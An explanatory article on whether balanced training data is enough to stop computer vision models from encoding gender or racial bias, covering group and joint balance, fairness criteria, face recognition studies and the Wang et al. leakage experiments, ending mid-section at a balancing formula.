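# Whether balanced training data is enough to prevent encoded bias in computer vision models

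## What a balanced dataset is, and what it means for a model to encode bias

Computer vision models describe what an image shows, such as the objects it contains, the activity under way, or the disease visible in a scan. Most learn from large collections of labelled images, which rarely show all kinds of people in the same situations. *Men Also Like Shopping* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2017) found that women made up about two thirds of the people cooking in one collection of activity photographs. A model trained on such photographs can learn to associate cooking with women as well as with pans and stoves, and may then predict "cooking" partly because the person in the picture is a woman. Gender here is a protected attribute, a personal characteristic on which the model's output should not improperly depend. Race and age are other common examples.

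An obvious remedy is to balance the data so that women and men appear equally often, either overall or with each label. People disagree about whether that is enough, largely because *Balanced Datasets Are Not Enough* (Wang, Zhao and colleagues, 2018; presented in 2019) found that balancing barely changed how much models' predictions revealed about gender beyond what the labels revealed. They disagree partly over the evidence and partly because they use "balanced" for more than one kind of dataset and "bias" for several different faults in a model.

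### How an image classifier learns

An image classifier is a function with a very large number of adjustable weights. During training, it receives a labelled image and outputs a probability for each possible label. A loss function then computes a number that is high when the model gave the correct label a low probability. The training algorithm shifts each weight slightly in the direction that lowers this loss, and repeats this over many small batches of images. In the standard procedure, empirical risk minimisation, the goal is the lowest average loss over the training set.

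Glocker, Jones and colleagues (2021), in *Algorithmic encoding of protected characteristics in image-based models for disease detection*, describe how a network turns an image into a prediction. Successive layers transform the pixels into a list of numbers, called the representation, at the second-to-last layer. In the network they used for chest X-rays, the list has 1,024 numbers. The last layer, called the prediction layer, multiplies each number by a weight and adds up the results to get a score for the label. Nobody assigns a meaning such as "stove" to any of the numbers, and no one can simply look up whether one of them has come to stand for "woman".

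The loss depends only on the model's outputs and the labels, not on the reasons behind an output. If aprons, kitchens or long hair appear more often in images labelled "cooking", responding to them lowers the loss, so training makes the model respond to them. This is often useful. As Zhao and colleagues point out, a spatula is easier to recognise once the model has detected that somebody is cooking. It becomes a fault when the cue has nothing to do with the task and fails on new images. Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020) named this shortcut learning in *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* and argued that many of deep learning's problems are symptoms of it.

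*On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning* (2023) distinguishes how reliably a feature indicates the label from how easily a network can extract it, and finds that networks over-rely on easy features at the expense of more reliable ones. In an experiment with coloured digits, *Deciphering Shortcut Learning from an Evolutionary Game Theory Perspective* (2026) reports that the network learned the colour rapidly at the start of training, while the digit itself became dominant only later. Glocker and colleagues warn that if race is easier to extract from a medical scan than disease is, a model will very likely use race as a shortcut wherever the two correlate in the data.

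A low average loss can hide a model's reliance on a shortcut, because the model does well on the many images where the shortcut holds. Hill, LaBonte and colleagues (2025) note in *On the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Last-layer Retraining* that accuracy can be no better than random guessing on the few images where the shortcut fails.

### Group balance and joint balance

Take an invented dataset of 400 photographs, each showing one person:

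| | Women | Men | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cooking | 150 | 50 | 200 |
| Not cooking | 50 | 150 | 200 |
| Total | 200 | 200 | 400 |

This dataset has group balance because women and men each make up half of it. It also has equal numbers of cooking and non-cooking images. Yet a model that used only gender, answering "cooking" for every woman and "not cooking" for every man, would be right on 300 of the 400 images. Training therefore encourages the model to use gender, because doing so lowers its training error.

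Joint balance requires each label to occur equally often with each group, which here means 100 images in every cell. The gender rule would then be right half the time, which is no better than chance. Schrouff, Bellot and colleagues (2024) state in *Mind the Graph When Balancing Data for Fairness or Robustness* that equalising the groups alone, or the labels alone, does not make label and attribute statistically independent. Joint balancing aims for that independence, but it can only balance attributes that someone has recorded. If the cooking women wear aprons and the cooking men do not, the dataset can still be jointly balanced by gender, and the difference will not appear in the table because nobody recorded aprons.

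Papers use different vocabulary, which causes confusion. In research on worst-case accuracy, a "group" is usually a combination of label and attribute, such as blond men, so "group-balanced" means joint balance. "Class-balanced" means only that the labels are equally common, and Hill and colleagues observe that balancing classes often leaves large imbalances within each class.

### Three ways to balance, and their costs

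Subsampling discards images from the larger cells. Balancing the table above would mean removing 100 images of cooking women and 100 of non-cooking men, which would leave 50 images per cell and halve the dataset. In real data the loss can be larger. Wang and colleagues subsampled a set of everyday photographs until each object appeared about as often with women as with men, and the training set shrank from 22,826 images to 6,156. Mean average precision, a standard recognition score out of 100, fell from 58.23 to 48.23. Balancing was difficult partly because each photograph contains several objects, so removing an image to fix the count for one object changes the counts for others. The researchers had to go through the objects repeatedly until the ratios settled, and even then got only to within 8% of exact equality.

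Oversampling keeps every image and repeats those from the smaller cells. Each of the 50 cooking men would appear three times as often as each cooking woman. The model sees the same few men repeatedly and can memorise them instead of learning what cooking looks like. LaBonte, Hill and colleagues (2024), in *The Group Robustness is in the Details*, observed this kind of damage on CelebA, a set of celebrity faces sorted into blond and non-blond. They balanced the two hair colours by oversampling, and over a long training run, accuracy on the group the model classified worst collapsed to a level no better than without balancing. They believe the model overfitted to the few blond men. Their runs were about three times longer than usual, and stopping at the right moment seemed to prevent the collapse, so the risk appears manageable.

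Reweighting keeps the same images but changes how much each one counts in the loss. In Schrouff and colleagues' formula, an image's weight is the share of images with its label times the share with its attribute, divided by the share with both. These weights make label and attribute independent. For a cooking man in the table, the weight is 0.5 × 0.5 / 0.125 = 2, and for a cooking woman it is 0.5 × 0.5 / 0.375 = 2/3. The 50 men then count as 100 images, and so do the 150 women. If a dataset has more men than women overall, the weights keep that overall ratio and make it the same for every label. Averaged over many draws, reweighting is equivalent to oversampling, and LaBonte and colleagues saw it collapse in much the same way.

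Subsampling can also reduce accuracy on a rare group when it balances only the labels. LaBonte and colleagues show this with Waterbirds, a benchmark in which land birds mostly appear on land backgrounds and water birds on water. Land birds outnumber water birds by more than three to one. Discarding land birds at random removes some of the already rare photographs of them on water, and accuracy on those photographs falls. In CelebA, the rare group, blond men, is in the smaller class, so subsampling keeps all of them and helps. On two of the three imbalanced datasets they tried, discarding some of the larger class and then oversampling the smaller one to make up the rest worked better than any single method.

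### COCO and imSitu, and the source of their gender labels

Joint balancing requires a group label for every training image, and most image collections do not include these labels. The debate over balanced data developed around two datasets for which researchers had to derive gender labels from text that annotators had written for other purposes.

COCO contains everyday photographs with labels for 80 types of object, from forks to skis, and five human-written captions per image. Its object labels do not distinguish men from women, so Zhao and colleagues used the captions. They labeled an image "man" or "woman" if any of its captions contained that word, and removed images whose captions mentioned both. They kept the 66 objects that occurred with men or women at least 100 times.

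imSitu contains about 125,000 photographs of activities. Each carries one verb, such as "cooking", and a set of roles with nouns to fill them: the agent, the tool, the place. Gender comes from the agent role, which an annotator may have filled with "man" or "woman". Zhao and colleagues dropped verbs that people rarely perform, such as "wagging", leaving 212 verbs and roughly 60,000 images. Both datasets are skewed. More than 45% of the verbs and 37% of the objects leaned towards one gender by more than two to one. In the versions that Wang and colleagues used for training, COCO had 16,225 images of men and 6,601 of women, while imSitu had 14,199 and 10,102.

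These labels record what an annotator saw and chose to write. *REVISE* (2020), a tool for measuring bias in image datasets, uses the same caption rule and describes the result as perceived binary gender. Neither gender identity nor sex assigned at birth can be inferred from an image. A photograph that every captioner described with "person" or "skier" gets no gender label. Asking annotators directly does not fully solve the problem. *Understanding and Evaluating Racial Biases in Image Captioning* (2021) collected gender and skin-colour labels for COCO from crowd workers and still calls such annotations "fundamentally imperfect". *Fairness and Bias Mitigation in Computer Vision*, a survey by Dehdashtian, He and colleagues (2024), describes this weakness as common to the whole field. So a "balanced" COCO is balanced only in the sense that captioners described equal numbers of images as showing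 a man and as showing a woman.

### Three things that people call bias

Dehdashtian and colleagues call "bias" an overloaded term, and in the argument about balanced data it can mean at least three things. The model may make more errors on one group than on another. Its predictions may follow a stereotype, such as labeling women as "cooking" more readily than men. Or the protected attribute may be recoverable from the model's representation. Researchers usually test for this by freezing the network, training a separate classifier on the representation to predict gender or race, and checking whether it does better than chance. Parikh, Petersen and colleagues (2026), in *Is invariance all you need for algorithmic fairness?*, define encoding this way, and add that above-chance recovery does not necessarily mean the model uses the attribute as a shortcut.

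Encoded bias, the subject of the 2019 dispute, is an association the model has learned between the attribute and the task, which shows in its representation or its predictions. It overlaps with these findings but is not the same as any of them, because one can occur without the other.

A model can make more errors on one gender than the other even if its predictions do not follow a stereotype. Suppose a model is tested on 100 cooking and 100 non-cooking images of each gender. For women, it labels 70 of the cooking images correctly and mislabels 30 of the non-cooking images as cooking. For men, it labels 90 of the cooking images correctly and mislabels 10 of the non-cooking images. It predicts "cooking" for 100 images of each gender, so its predictions favour neither, but it is wrong on 30% of the images of women and 10% of the images of men.

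An attribute can be recoverable from a model's features without either of the other faults. Glocker and colleagues give the example of a network trained to sort coloured shapes by colour. A new classifier may be able to identify shape perfectly from the network's features, even though the network does not use shape to decide colour. In tests on chest X-rays, they found that a new classifier could recognise patients' race about as well from the features of a network trained only on ordinary photographs as from those of a disease-detection model. Even with features from a network with random weights, the classifier did better than chance. Some of what such tests detect is therefore present in the images themselves and is weak evidence of what the model learned.

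Real disease models show the same separation. *Encoding Versus Linear Use of Patient Characteristics in Chest X-Ray Foundation Models* (Kim, Kim and colleagues, 2026) measured how well patient characteristics could be recovered from the models' representations. It used AUROC, the probability that a classifier ranks a random positive case above a random negative one (0.5 is chance, 1 is perfect). The AUROC for patients' sex was 0.942, yet removing the sex signal lowered the AUROC for findings such as fluid around the lungs by less than 0.001. The removal was linear, and a more flexible classifier could still recover sex afterwards, so the predictions may still depend on sex in ways this test missed. Removing the race signal lowered the AUROC for findings by 0.0015 on average, while the performance gap between racial groups averaged 0.069. The removed part of the race signal is therefore unlikely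 to be the main source of that gap.

Bias amplification is a narrower idea that concerns the second finding, stereotyped predictions. It is the amount by which an association in a model's predictions exceeds the same association in the data. In Zhao and colleagues' example, women made up 66% of the people cooking in the training images but 84% in the model's predictions. For "serving", the male share dropped from 40% to 12%. A model that exactly reproduced the associations in a heavily skewed dataset would have no amplification, however stereotyped its predictions were. Because their models mostly did not predict gender, Wang and colleagues instead compared how well a separate classifier could recover gender from the model's predictions with how well it could do so from the labels.

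### Demographic parity and equalized odds

Researchers can test these complaints using two formal criteria. Both are easiest to see if we treat the 400 photographs in the table as a test set, in which 150 of the 200 women and 50 of the 200 men are cooking.

Demographic parity requires the model to give each prediction at the same rate in every group. A model that predicts "cooking" for 100 women and 100 men satisfies it. At best, this model finds 100 of the 150 women who cook and all 50 of the men who do, but wrongly predicts "cooking" for 50 other men, so it errs on a quarter of each group. No model that satisfies parity can do better in total. Parikh and colleagues explain that the error rates of the two groups must then add up to at least the difference between their true rates (here 75% minus 25%). In *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning*, Hardt, Price and Srebro (2016) object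 to parity because it rules out even a perfect predictor whenever the true rates differ. They also object that it permits careful decisions for one group and careless ones for the other, provided both groups get each prediction at the same rate, as with the model above that erred on 30% of women and 10% of men.

Their alternative, equalized odds, requires the same true-positive rate and the same false-positive rate in every group. A model satisfies it if, for example, it recognises 80% of the people who are cooking and wrongly flags 10% of those who are not, whatever their gender. This model predicts "cooking" for 125 of 200 women (120 correctly) and 55 of 200 men (40 correctly), or 62.5% against 27.5%, so it fails demographic parity. Someone who counts any difference in prediction rates as a stereotype would call it biased. But it does not amplify the gender imbalance in the data, since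 women are 69% of the predicted cooks and 75% of the real ones.

Joint balance removes the conflict between the two criteria, because the true rates are then equal and a perfect model meets both. The conflict returns when the true rates diverge. Parikh and colleagues trained models on tabular data with equal true rates and forced the representation to be similar in both groups. They then tested the models on populations whose true rates increasingly diverged, and the gap in prediction rates grew from 0.02 to 0.19. When they instead aligned the representation separately within each outcome, the gap in error rates stayed small, at 0.05 before the shift and 0.03 after it.

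## The view that balanced data is the remedy, and its record in face analysis

The simplest response to a model that works badly for some people is to train it on more images of those people. If a group makes up only 4% of the images, a model can do badly on it with little effect on the average loss that training minimises. Adding images of the group gives it more weight in that average and also adds variety, which repeating or reweighting a few old images cannot do. *Exploring Causes of Demographic Variations In Face Recognition Accuracy* (2023), a review, describes the expectation that if skewed data causes the accuracy gap between men and women, gender-balanced training should remove or greatly reduce it.

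The strongest form of the remedy is to collect new images instead of discarding old ones, which avoids the accuracy loss that Wang and colleagues saw when they subsampled COCO. Researchers have tested the idea extensively on faces, where "bias" usually means that a system makes more errors on one group than on another.

### Gender Shades

Much of the view's influence comes from *Gender Shades* (Buolamwini and Gebru, 2018), an audit of three commercial products, from Microsoft, IBM and the Chinese company Face++, that labelled faces as male or female. Existing test sets were too unbalanced for this. In IJB-A, a US government benchmark, 59.4% of the people were lighter-skinned men and 4.4% were darker-skinned women. So Buolamwini and Gebru built their own set from the official portraits of 1,270 members of parliament in Rwanda, Senegal, South Africa, Iceland, Finland and Sweden. A dermatologist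 assigned each person to one of six skin types, which they merged into "lighter" and "darker".

The products' overall accuracy ranged from 87.9% to 93.7%. The errors were very unevenly distributed:

| Error rate (%) | Darker women | Darker men | Lighter women | Lighter men |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | 20.8 | 6.0 | 1.7 | 0.0 |
| Face++ | 34.5 | 0.7 | 6.0 | 0.8 |
| IBM | 34.7 | 12.0 | 7.1 | 0.3 |

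Buolamwini and Gebru tested whether picture quality explained this, since the European portraits tended to be sharper and more uniform in pose. They looked at South Africa alone, where the portraits were consistent and the parliamentarians had a wide range of skin types. The error rates for darker women were still between 23.8% and 36.0%, while those for lighter men were at most 1.6%.

The audit measured the errors but could not establish their cause. None of the companies mentioned the training data in their documentation. Buolamwini and Gebru suggested that darker skin might be correlated with facial shapes or ways of presenting gender that were rarer in that data. This is plausible, but it is a conjecture, since no outsider had seen the datasets.

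By the time Raji and Buolamwini repeated the audit for *Actionable Auditing* (2019), all three companies had released new versions, and the error rate for darker women had fallen to 1.5% at Microsoft, 4.1% at Face++ and 17.0% at IBM. Supporters of balanced data often cite this improvement, but Microsoft said it had improved its classifier as well as expanding its training data, so it is unclear how much the new images contributed to its result.

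### Balanced face datasets

Researchers outside the companies built balanced datasets that anyone could inspect. FairFace, by Kärkkäinen and Joo (2021), contains about 108,000 photographs split roughly equally among seven racial groups, with labels for gender and age. Kärkkäinen and Joo reported that a model trained on it to recognise these attributes was more accurate on new datasets than models trained on earlier collections, and more consistent across race and gender. This supports the view, although the training datasets differed in more than their racial proportions.

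BUPT-Balancedface is for a different task, recognising individuals. It contains about 1.3 million images of 28,000 celebrities, 7,000 from each of four groups that its makers, Mei Wang and Weihong Deng, called African, Asian, Caucasian and Indian. A companion test set, Racial Faces in the Wild (RFW), has 6,000 pairs of photographs for each group. Wang and Deng found that models trained on the balanced set still did worse on the three non-Caucasian groups, and they developed a training method to correct for the difference.

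In this task, a network turns each photograph into a representation, and the system compares two representations to get a similarity score. If the score exceeds a threshold, the system classifies the photographs as showing the same person. It can err by matching photographs of two different people (a false match) or by failing to match two photographs of the same person (a false non-match).

In face recognition, the training labels are people's identities. Each person belongs to only one group in the data, so the same label cannot occur equally often with men and women, and joint balance is impossible. Researchers can only equalise the number of people and images in each group, so the face recognition experiments test group balance.

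### Varying the share of women

Albiero, Zhang and Bowyer (2020), in *How Does Gender Balance In Training Data Affect Face Recognition Accuracy?*, trained the same type of network 42 times, using three loss functions and two training collections, VGGFace2 and the larger and cleaner MS1MV2. For each combination, they trained on the full collection, on a version balanced by removing men, and on five smaller sets of equal size in which the share of women ranged from 0% to 100%. They measured how many same-person pairs each network accepted at a threshold that also accepted one in 100,000 pairs of different people.

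Balancing sometimes helped a lot. With the simplest loss function and VGGFace2, it raised women's accuracy on photographs of African Americans from 70.1% to 84.8%. Men's accuracy also rose, from 91.4% to 94.6%, even though the researchers had removed more than 1,600 men from the training data. The gap between men and women fell from 21.3 to 9.8 percentage points.

The benefit mostly disappeared with the strongest combination, which paired MS1MV2 with a loss function that pushes different people's representations further apart. On IJB-B, a difficult set of celebrity images from the web, balancing reduced the gap from 26.8 points to 17.7, but only because men's accuracy fell more than women's, which dropped from 25.7% to 22.3%. Men scored higher in 22 of the 24 comparisons with balanced training.

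The five smaller sets isolate the effect of the mix, because they contain equal numbers of people and images. These are the results for the strongest combination on IJB-B and on MORPH, a collection of photographs taken under controlled conditions (here only those of Caucasians):

| Women in training data | MORPH: men (%) | MORPH: women (%) | IJB-B: men (%) | IJB-B: women (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
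| 100% | 90.91 | 97.71 | 35.37 | 19.44 |
| 75% | 98.59 | 97.57 | 38.23 | 24.24 |
| 50% | 99.24 | 97.45 | 51.74 | 27.15 |
| 25% | 99.21 | 96.51 | 43.38 | 22.95 |
| 0% | 99.50 | 94.94 | 38.79 | 20.39 |

The MORPH columns support the basic premise of the balancing view. Women do worst when the network has trained on no women, and men do worst when it has trained on no men. But equal shares do not produce equal accuracy. With this combination, the gap was smallest at 75% women on all four test sets. (According to the paper's abstract, training on more men than women minimised the gap, but the tables and conclusion both give 75% women.) But in both tests shown here, moving from 50% to 75% women narrowed the gap mainly by lowering men's accuracy, and on IJB-B women's accuracy fell too.

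Women also benefited less reliably than men from training on their own group. Across all combinations, men's accuracy peaked with all-male training in 20 of 24 cases, while women's peaked with all-female training in only 6. If the only problem were too few women in the training data, the two figures should be similar.

### Varying the racial mix

Gwilliam, Hegde and colleagues (2021), in *Rethinking Common Assumptions to Mitigate Racial Bias in Face Recognition Datasets*, did a similar experiment with race. They drew 89 training sets from BUPT-Balancedface, each with 5,000 people and 18 images per person, and changed only the shares of the four groups. They tested the resulting models on RFW and used the variance of the four accuracies as their measure of bias. Four of the mixes are shown here:

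| Training mix | African (%) | Asian (%) | Caucasian (%) | Indian (%) | Variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal shares | 71.68 | 71.70 | 80.68 | 75.25 | 13.53 |
| 30% African, others equal | 73.00 | 71.77 | 79.32 | 75.15 | 8.24 |
| 40% African, others equal | 74.53 | 71.85 | 80.33 | 75.57 | 9.40 |
| 30% Caucasian, others equal | 71.88 | 71.62 | 80.00 | 75.00 | 11.40 |

With equal shares, the model was nine points more accurate on Caucasian faces than on African or Asian ones. Gwilliam and colleagues emphasise that a mix with 30% African faces had a much lower variance and almost the same average accuracy, but the balanced run it was compared with may simply have been unlucky. Of the 22 mixes closest to equal shares, 21 had a lower variance than the balanced one. These included the mix with extra Caucasian faces, and it is hard to see why adding faces from the best-recognised group should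 make a model fairer. There is much stronger evidence that the gap persists, since accuracy was above 79% on Caucasian faces and below 74% on African and Asian ones in all 23 mixes, including the balanced one.

Training on a single group did not always produce the best accuracy on that group. A model trained only on African faces recognised African faces far better than one trained only on Caucasian faces (85.5% against 71.5%), as the balancing view predicts. But a model trained only on Asian faces scored 71.8% on Asian faces, lower than models trained only on African faces (75.0%) or only on Caucasian faces (76.4%). The same thing happened with Indian faces, and with all four training methods tested.

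One possible reason is that Asian and Indian faces in BUPT-Balancedface tend to fill more of the picture than they do in the RFW test photographs, whereas African and Caucasian faces are closer to the test conditions. A dataset with the same number of people from each group can therefore still provide more useful training material for some groups than for others.

Gwilliam and colleagues also found that, in all but one comparison, adding images of people already in the training data raised accuracy more than adding new people. They started with 2,500 people per group and ten images of each person, then added 12,500 images to one group, either as five more images of each existing person or as ten images each of 1,250 new people. Adding more images of the same Caucasian people raised accuracy on African faces almost as much as on Caucasian ones.

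### Recent work and synthetic faces

Newer work on real photographs also finds that balancing is not enough. In *Bias Mitigation in Face Recognition via Demographic-based Supervised Contrastive Learning*, Linghu, Mohammad and colleagues (2026) trained on BUPT-Balancedface and on a larger, unbalanced set. They report that balancing alone does not give the fairest system and can reduce overall accuracy.

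Linghu and colleagues explain that border control and similar uses allow very few false matches, so the operator sets a high threshold that only a few unusually similar pairs of strangers exceed. Balancing can bring the groups' average scores for strangers closer together, but false matches depend on the highest scores. Their method therefore trains the network to separate the most similar-looking strangers within each group. They also warn that many studies choose a separate threshold for each group, which makes a system look fairer than it would be in use, where the same threshold applies to everyone.

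Synthetic faces can provide images of under-represented groups without photographing anyone. In *SynthFaces*, Karpukhin, Bobkov and colleagues (2026) trained a generator that accepts race, age and gender as settings, and used it to make 500,000 training images of 10,000 invented people, with demographic groups in equal shares. They compared a face recogniser trained on these images with two others trained on synthetic data. Their measure divides the false non-match rate of the worst-served racial group by the overall rate, so 1 means no group does worse than average. Averaged over five standard tests, the ratio was 1.10 for their model, 1.28 for one competitor and 1.53 for the other.

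This is the most favourable recent result for balancing in face recognition, but the comparison does not isolate the effect of balance. The model with the ratio of 1.53 used a smaller network and about 300,000 images. Karpukhin and colleagues acknowledge that the fairer model also had lower overall accuracy.

Generating equal numbers of faces does not guarantee equal variety either. The researchers had to filter the faces they generated for some rare combinations of race and age because they were too similar to one another. They attribute this to the scarcity of those combinations in the real photographs used to train the generator. *Beyond Real Faces* (2025), a review of synthetic face datasets, found that models did best on Caucasian faces in RFW regardless of which dataset they were trained on, and that models trained on synthetic data usually did worst on African faces.

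### Unequal shares and stereotyped labels

Researchers can test expression recognition in a way they can't test identity recognition, because each expression can occur in every group. A dataset lacks group balance if it has too few women overall, and it lacks joint balance if, for example, most of the happy faces are women and most of the angry ones are men.

Dominguez-Catena, Paternain and colleagues (2025), in *Biased Heritage*, created the two faults separately in AffectNet, a large collection of faces from the internet with labels for emotions. They first balanced the data, then drew training sets in which they varied one of three things:

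- the share of women, or of white people, in every emotion at once;
- that share among the happy faces only;
- that share among the angry and sad faces, in opposite directions.

They did this at 11 levels for both gender and race and repeated each run three times, which gave 198 trained models.

Stereotyped labels affected the models' predictions more than unequal group shares did. When the researchers varied the share of women in every emotion between 20% and 80%, the model's departure from demographic parity hardly changed. It grew much more when they skewed the share in particular emotions, especially when they skewed angry and sad in opposite directions. Across all the experiments, this departure had a correlation of 0.70 with how strongly emotion and group were associated in the training data, and close to zero with unequal group shares.

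In the experiments that varied only the groups' overall shares, however, imbalance correlated at 0.83 with differences in how often the model recognised each group's expressions correctly. Too few images of a group therefore seem to contribute to poorer recognition of that group, while skewed labels seem to contribute to stereotyped predictions. Someone who wants to prevent a model from stereotyping women as happy and men as angry should check the gender balance within each emotion first.

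Dominguez-Catena and colleagues also found that skewed training data increased the models' overall error rate, and argue that fairness and accuracy need not conflict. But for each attribute, they compared skewed and balanced training sets of the same size, so the comparison doesn't measure how much accuracy is lost when balancing requires discarding images. Balancing the dataset by race, while leaving room to vary each group's share, reduced about 283,000 images to roughly 15,000, far fewer than in the gender experiments. The models in the race experiments made more errors, which the researchers attribute to the smaller training sets. The gender and race labels came from a classifier trained on FairFace, because AffectNet doesn't include them.

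### Other explanations for the remaining gaps

If balanced training data does not give equal accuracy, some of the difference must come from elsewhere. Hair is one candidate, as the title of *Is Face Recognition Sexist? No, Gendered Hairstyles and Biology Are* (2020) suggests. Long hair can cover parts of the face and leave the system less to compare.

Yet simple versions of this explanation do not account for the whole gap. A separate study, *Analysis of Gender Inequality In Face Recognition Accuracy* (Albiero, Krishnapriya and colleagues, 2020), found that similarity scores tended to be higher for photographs of two different women than for photographs of two different men, and lower for two photographs of the same woman than for two of the same man. Both tendencies make errors more likely for women. The difference remained after balanced training, and also when the researchers used only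 photographs with neutral expressions, only those with the face level with the camera, or only those with the forehead free of hair and hats.

Wu and Bowyer (2023), in *What Should Be Balanced in a "Balanced" Face Recognition Dataset?*, controlled more closely for the visible area of the face by comparing only pairs of photographs in which almost the same area was visible. For pairs showing the same person, this reduced the gap between women and men by 24% on average, though it did not help for Indian faces. When they also removed men with facial hair, the gap widened again, and for Black and Indian people it became larger than at the start. Beards may have made men harder to recognise and so hidden part of the difference.

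Image quality matters too. Wu and Bowyer found that several datasets described as balanced vary widely in brightness, head pose and sharpness. They built a test set from well-lit, sharp, frontal photographs, with fewer mislabelled identities, and compared it with an existing balanced test set from the same source. They set the match threshold for each set using false matches among white men. Asian women had 53 times as many false matches as white men in the older set and 16 times as many in the new one. For Black women, the figure fell only from 36 to 30. Poor photographs and wrong labels seem to explain a good part of the disparity for Asian women but little of it for Black women.

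The number of layers in a network can also affect the accuracy gap between groups. Wu and Bowyer tested a 50-layer and a 100-layer network trained on the same data with the same loss function. Accuracy was 11.8 points lower for Asian women than for Asian men with the 50-layer network, and 6.8 points lower with the 100-layer network. The gap between white women and white men stayed at about three points. This is another reason not to credit balance alone for the SynthFaces result, since that model had 100 layers and its least fair competitor had 50.

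Supporters of balancing can reasonably reply that a dataset with equal numbers of women and men is still balanced on too few traits if the two groups differ in lighting, pose or face size. The failure of such a dataset is weak evidence of what a properly balanced one could do. The Asian and Indian faces in BUPT-Balancedface fit this reply well. The reply also fits the fact that controlling for photographic conditions reduces some gaps.

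But this reply makes the remedy much harder to carry out. Every additional trait needs a label or a measurement, and every restriction removes images. Wu and Bowyer began with nearly 3 million photographs and ended with about 177,000, which showed 3,631 white men and 188 Black women. They were building a test set for comparing pairs, where equal numbers matter little, but a training set would need both the controls and equal numbers. The reply also risks circularity, because its supporters can always attribute a remaining gap to a trait that nobody has balanced yet, so the claim is testable only if they name the traits in advance.

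### Commercial systems and the law

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) runs the largest public tests of face recognition software, using finished algorithms that companies submit. Its main study of demographic differences, by Grother, Ngan and Hanaoka (2019), found that false match rates often differed between groups by a factor of 10 and sometimes by more than 100. False match rates were generally highest for West African, East African and East Asian faces and lowest for Eastern European ones, but several algorithms developed in China had low rates for East Asian faces. This indirectly supports the balancing view, since Chinese developers probably trained on more East Asian faces.

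Singal (2026), in *NIST FRTE 1:1 update shows shifting leaders, persistent demographic disparities*, reports that the disparities remained in the results of September 2026, although the ranking of the leading algorithms had changed. Their apparent size depends partly on the measure, and Sanon (2026), in *Certifying fairness in face recognition*, reports research showing that no single fairness metric is reliable for measuring them. NIST's results cannot show whether balancing works, because most vendors do not disclose their training data. A persistent gap may mean that balancing failed or that the vendor never tried it.

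Article 10 of the EU's AI Act requires providers of high-risk AI systems to examine their training data for bias. The data must also be relevant and sufficiently representative of the people on whom the system will be used, which does not have to mean equal shares of each group. The Act as adopted in 2024 applied these requirements to most high-risk systems from August 2, 2026, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying them, until December 2027 at the latest for uses such as biometric identification.

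## The view that balanced data is not enough: the 2019 leakage experiments

Joint balance is impossible in face recognition, but a dataset of objects or activities can in principle contain as many men as women for every label, since anyone can cook or ride a bicycle. Wang and colleagues tested joint balance on COCO and imSitu and found that it barely changed how much more the models' predictions revealed about gender than the labels did.

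The 2018 version of the paper, *Adversarial Removal of Gender from Deep Image Representations*, focused on a training method for removing gender information, and its abstract did not mention balanced data. By the October 2019 conference, the balancing result was in the title, and the abstract described it as surprising.

### Measuring leakage

The idea of leakage came from research on text. In *Adversarial Removal of Demographic Attributes from Text Data*, Elazar and Goldberg (2018) trained networks on tweets for simple tasks, such as deciding whether a tweet was positive or whether it mentioned another user. They counted the writer's race, gender or age as leaked if a second network, the attacker, could recover it from the first network's representation.

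Elazar and Goldberg's datasets were jointly balanced, so guessing would have been right 50% of the time. The attacker was right between 59.4% and 71.5% of the time, depending on the task and the attribute. When they skewed the labels towards particular groups, leakage of race from the sentiment task rose from 64.5% to 73.5%, while leakage of age rose only from 59.4% to 59.7%. Balance therefore reduced leakage by very different amounts and never eliminated it. The race figures are an extreme case, because the race labels came partly from the dialect of the tweets.

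Wang and colleagues pointed the attacker at a model's predictions instead of its representation, so anything it recovers has reached the output.

They started with the labels. Dataset leakage is the attacker's accuracy when it has to guess gender from an image's true labels alone:

λD = (1/N) Σ 1[f(Yᵢ) = gᵢ]

Here N is the number of images, Yᵢ is the list of true labels for image i, gᵢ is the recorded gender, f is the attacker, and 1[…] equals 1 when the guess is right and 0 otherwise. In the invented table of 400 photographs, 150 of the 200 cooking images show women and 150 of the 200 others show men. The attacker's best rule is to answer "woman" for cooking and "man" for everything else, which is right for 300 images, so dataset leakage is 75%. With 100 images in every cell, no rule does better than random guessing, and leakage is 50%. A COCO image gives the attacker more information, because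 its labels list which of 79 objects are present.

Model leakage uses the same formula with the model's predictions, Ŷᵢ, in place of the true labels, and a new attacker trained on those predictions:

λM = (1/N) Σ 1[f(Ŷᵢ) = gᵢ]

Subtracting the leakage of the true labels from that of the model's predictions would be misleading, because the true labels contain no mistakes and the predictions contain many, and mistakes weaken any association between label and gender. Suppose a model is right about cooking in 80% of the 400 photographs, and an attacker can recover gender from its predictions 70% of the time. The model appears to leak less than the labels, at 70% against 75%. Flipping a random 20% of the true labels makes them as inaccurate as the model. The "cooking" label then applies to 130 women and 70 men, and the attacker's best rule is right only 65% of the time. The model leaks five percentage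 points more than these equally inaccurate labels.

This is why Wang and colleagues randomly flipped true labels before measuring dataset leakage. If a is the model's accuracy and r(Yᵢ, a) is the label list after enough flips to bring it down to a, then

λD(a) = (1/N) Σ 1[f(r(Yᵢ, a)) = gᵢ]

and bias amplification is

Δ = λM(a) − λD(a).

The flips are unrelated to gender, so if the model's own mistakes were too, Δ would be about zero. A positive Δ means that the predictions carry information about gender that the labels, plus random error, do not. For a, Wang and colleagues used the F1 score, which combines the share of predicted labels that are correct with the share of true labels that the model finds. Plain accuracy would be a poor choice because most objects are absent from most photographs, so a model that predicted nothing would look accurate.

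Zhao and colleagues' earlier measure of amplification could not have answered the question. Tokas, Nair and Kerner (2024) point out in *DPA* that balanced data has no association between gender and label for a model to exaggerate, so such measures return zero whatever the model has learned from the rest of the picture.

### The models and the balanced datasets

The recognition models were ResNet-50s, 50-layer image networks pretrained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. They predicted objects in COCO and activities in imSitu, but not gender. The attacker was a much smaller network, with four layers and 300 units in each hidden layer, that received the predictions but not the images.

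A weak attacker would understate leakage, so Wang and colleagues tried seven versions of it on the original COCO data, changing the number and size of its layers and the amount of training data. Estimates of model leakage ranged from 68.54% to 71.03%. The low estimates came from an attacker with a single layer and from one trained on a quarter of the data. The four-layer attacker's estimate, 70.46%, was near the top, so the attacker's exact design probably matters little.

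To balance the data, they required that for every label y

1/α ≤ (images of men with y) / (images of women with y) ≤ α.

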